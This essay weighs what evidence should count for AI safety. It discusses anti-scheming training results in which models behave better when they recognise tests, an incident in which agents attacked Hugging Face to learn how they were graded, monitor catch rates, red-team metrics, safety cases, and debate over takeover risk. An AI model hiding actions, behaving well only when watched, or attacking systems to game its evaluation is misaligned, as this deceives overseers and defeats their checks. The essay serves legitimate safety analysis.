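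In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from users. The rate of covert actions by one model, o3, fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Recognizing a test does not necessarily change behavior, but when the researchers varied how much the models reasoned about being tested, they found that awareness of a test made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

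Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of tasks, but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80 percent of tests, developers will measure a rate of 0.2 percent. If it recognizes 99 percent, they will measure 0.01 percent. A lower measured rate could therefore mean that the model has become safer, or only that it has become better at recognizing tests.

By February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* listed altering behavior to evade evaluation as a warning sign. The July incident showed that recognizing a test can also make behavior worse, because the agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. A test can therefore overstate some dangers and understate others.

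Because most ordinary use is not a test, a long record of good behavior in real work is better evidence of a model's usual conduct than a perfect score on an obvious test. But such a record would not reveal a model that behaves well only until it has enough power to do otherwise. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor called deception of this kind "a mere engineering problem", and argued that developers can detect it by examining a model's internal workings and using other AI systems. This is a reasonable research plan, but the detectors may not improve as fast as the models they examine.

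### Concern that no evidence could lower

People who worry about AI can make the opposite mistake by treating every incident as a warning and every quiet year as luck. No evidence could then reassure them.

Under Bayes' rule, anyone who counts a serious incident as evidence of danger must also count a quiet year as some evidence of safety. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI development is on a dangerous path. They expect a serious incident in 60 percent of years if it is, and in 20 percent of years if it isn't. An incident should raise their estimate to 75 percent, and a quiet year should lower it to 33 percent. A quiet year is weak evidence only if an incident would also be weak evidence, or if they thought an incident was unlikely that year even on a dangerous path.

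Sceptics can make the same mistake by treating a quiet record as evidence of safety and incidents as evidence that people find faults early. Kapoor and Narayanan partly avoid it, because they have admitted errors and evidence could count against their continuity hypothesis. The hypothesis would be much less plausible if the first sign of a new kind of misbehavior were a major disaster, or if investigators found that agents had hidden such misbehavior for years.

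Deciding beforehand what would raise or lower concern is one way to keep it tied to evidence. Before the summer's incidents, the Institute for Security and Technology published a scale of five warning levels. At Level 0, nobody has observed signs of loss of control. At Level 1, signs appear only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* later placed the summer's incidents at Level 2.

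Concern can fall as well as rise on such a scale, at least if old incidents eventually stop counting. But researchers who look for strange behavior will usually find some, so a return to Level 0 is unlikely even if AI becomes safer. The levels also measure how far the signs have spread, not the probability of a catastrophe.

### What should count as evidence for a new model

Developers can measure the safety margin instead of waiting for it to run out. For example, they could ask skilled attackers to defeat a new model's safeguards and record how long it takes. If the attackers needed 20 hours with the previous model and two with the new one, the margin has shrunk, even if neither model has caused an incident.

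Developers can also measure how reliably the intended safeguard catches faults. A company could plant 100 dangerous actions among an agent's ordinary ones and count how many its monitor catches. Even if the monitor caught all 100, it might still miss up to 3 percent of similar actions, and real dangerous actions could be harder to spot than planted ones.

Forecasts are useful if they could easily be wrong and developers publish them before release. A prediction that a model will not cause a catastrophe is nearly useless as a test because almost every forecaster would get it right. A developer could instead predict how often the model will go beyond what users asked it to do, and outsiders could compare the prediction with what happens in real use. If the model did so five times as often as predicted, the developer would learn that it did not understand the model, even if none of the failures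 did any harm.

In several other industries, companies must make a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a particular system is safe enough. OpenAI describes full safety cases for AI as an aspiration, and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability. This is also a reason to make a new case for each model instead of copying the last one. Barkett and colleagues suggest that before a release, staff should imagine that it has failed and work out the chain of decisions that could have led to the failure.

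Outsiders need to be able to check these arguments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that four outside organizations would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include on-site access, discussions with employees, rules on conflicts of interest and a process for resolving disputes. This is better than relying on the company's own account, but the assessors still need OpenAI's cooperation. Barkett and colleagues want assessors whose access and funding do not depend on the companies they examine.

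### Where Christiano and the sceptics part

Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to be able to make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years (Christiano, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026).

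In November, Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance of a takeover within three years at about 50 percent if development continues as fast as possible. That is consistent with the 15 percent estimate, which allows for the possibility that people slow down. Christiano describes his September figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model.

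Christiano's argument depends on AI systems taking over AI research. Better systems would do better research, which would produce still better systems. He thinks this could bring more algorithmic progress in six months than there has been in the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Developers also train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He told Patel that companies' methods of assessing risk are probably not mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong.

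Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may become much more capable, but they expect outside limits to slow its effects. A system cannot learn from patients, drivers or whole organizations at the speed of a computer, and people can restrict its access while it learns. They also argue that strict government limits on AI would be costly and would probably delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only a few months. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, is more dismissive of the danger because most AI systems that match or exceed human performance are predictable and controllable. That may be true, but the dispute is about a small number of general-purpose agents, which would barely affect a count of all AI systems.

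Both sides agree that companies should strengthen their safeguards, but they disagree about whether people will have time to learn from small failures before a large one. Christiano said in Toronto that recent events were roughly what one might expect "shortly before something really bad". Kapoor and Narayanan would expect similar incidents if faults come to light early, so the incidents alone are weak evidence for either side.

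The speed of automated research would be a better test. Christiano reports that OpenAI predicts AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. If that happens and progress speeds up only slightly, the main reason for his short timetable will be much weaker. If progress speeds up as much as he expects, a company could train several new generations of models before customers had much experience with the first.
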